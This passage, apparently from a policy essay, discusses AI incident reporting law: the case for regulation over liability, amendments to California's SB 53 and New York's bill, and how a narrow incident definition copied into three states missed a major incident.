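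That is the main reason others believe liability fails without regulation. Missing records and bankrupt defendants could also weaken suits over agents, as they did earlier suits. Arnold and Llerena would let officials investigate incidents and write detailed reporting rules, which a legislature could not easily keep up to date. They would also let companies combine incidents into anonymous periodic reports, so that searching harder for problems does not hurt a company. The totals could show a rise in minor errors that would not appear in any single incident report, if officials asked companies to include minor errors.

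The sponsors of California's law had wanted it to do more. Late amendments removed liability provisions and other remedies from the California and New York bills, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Eight members of Congress had called the risks that bill addressed "hypothetical" before Newsom vetoed it. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim about SB 1047 and had an obvious interest in being right, but the bill would have required annual outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing before July.

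Dickinson and Frazier, who used California's furniture rule to argue against early AI laws, could draw a different lesson from SB 53. Legislators had to guess which incidents would matter, and their definition missed the first major one within seven months. By then New York had adopted the same wording, and Illinois adopted it in July. Newsom's office says SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but correcting the definition everywhere would now take votes in three legislatures. The mistake has done less damage than the furniture rule did, because an overly narrow reporting rule does not expose people to harmful chemicals, but it could still do harm if officials take the absence of reports to mean that there were no incidents.
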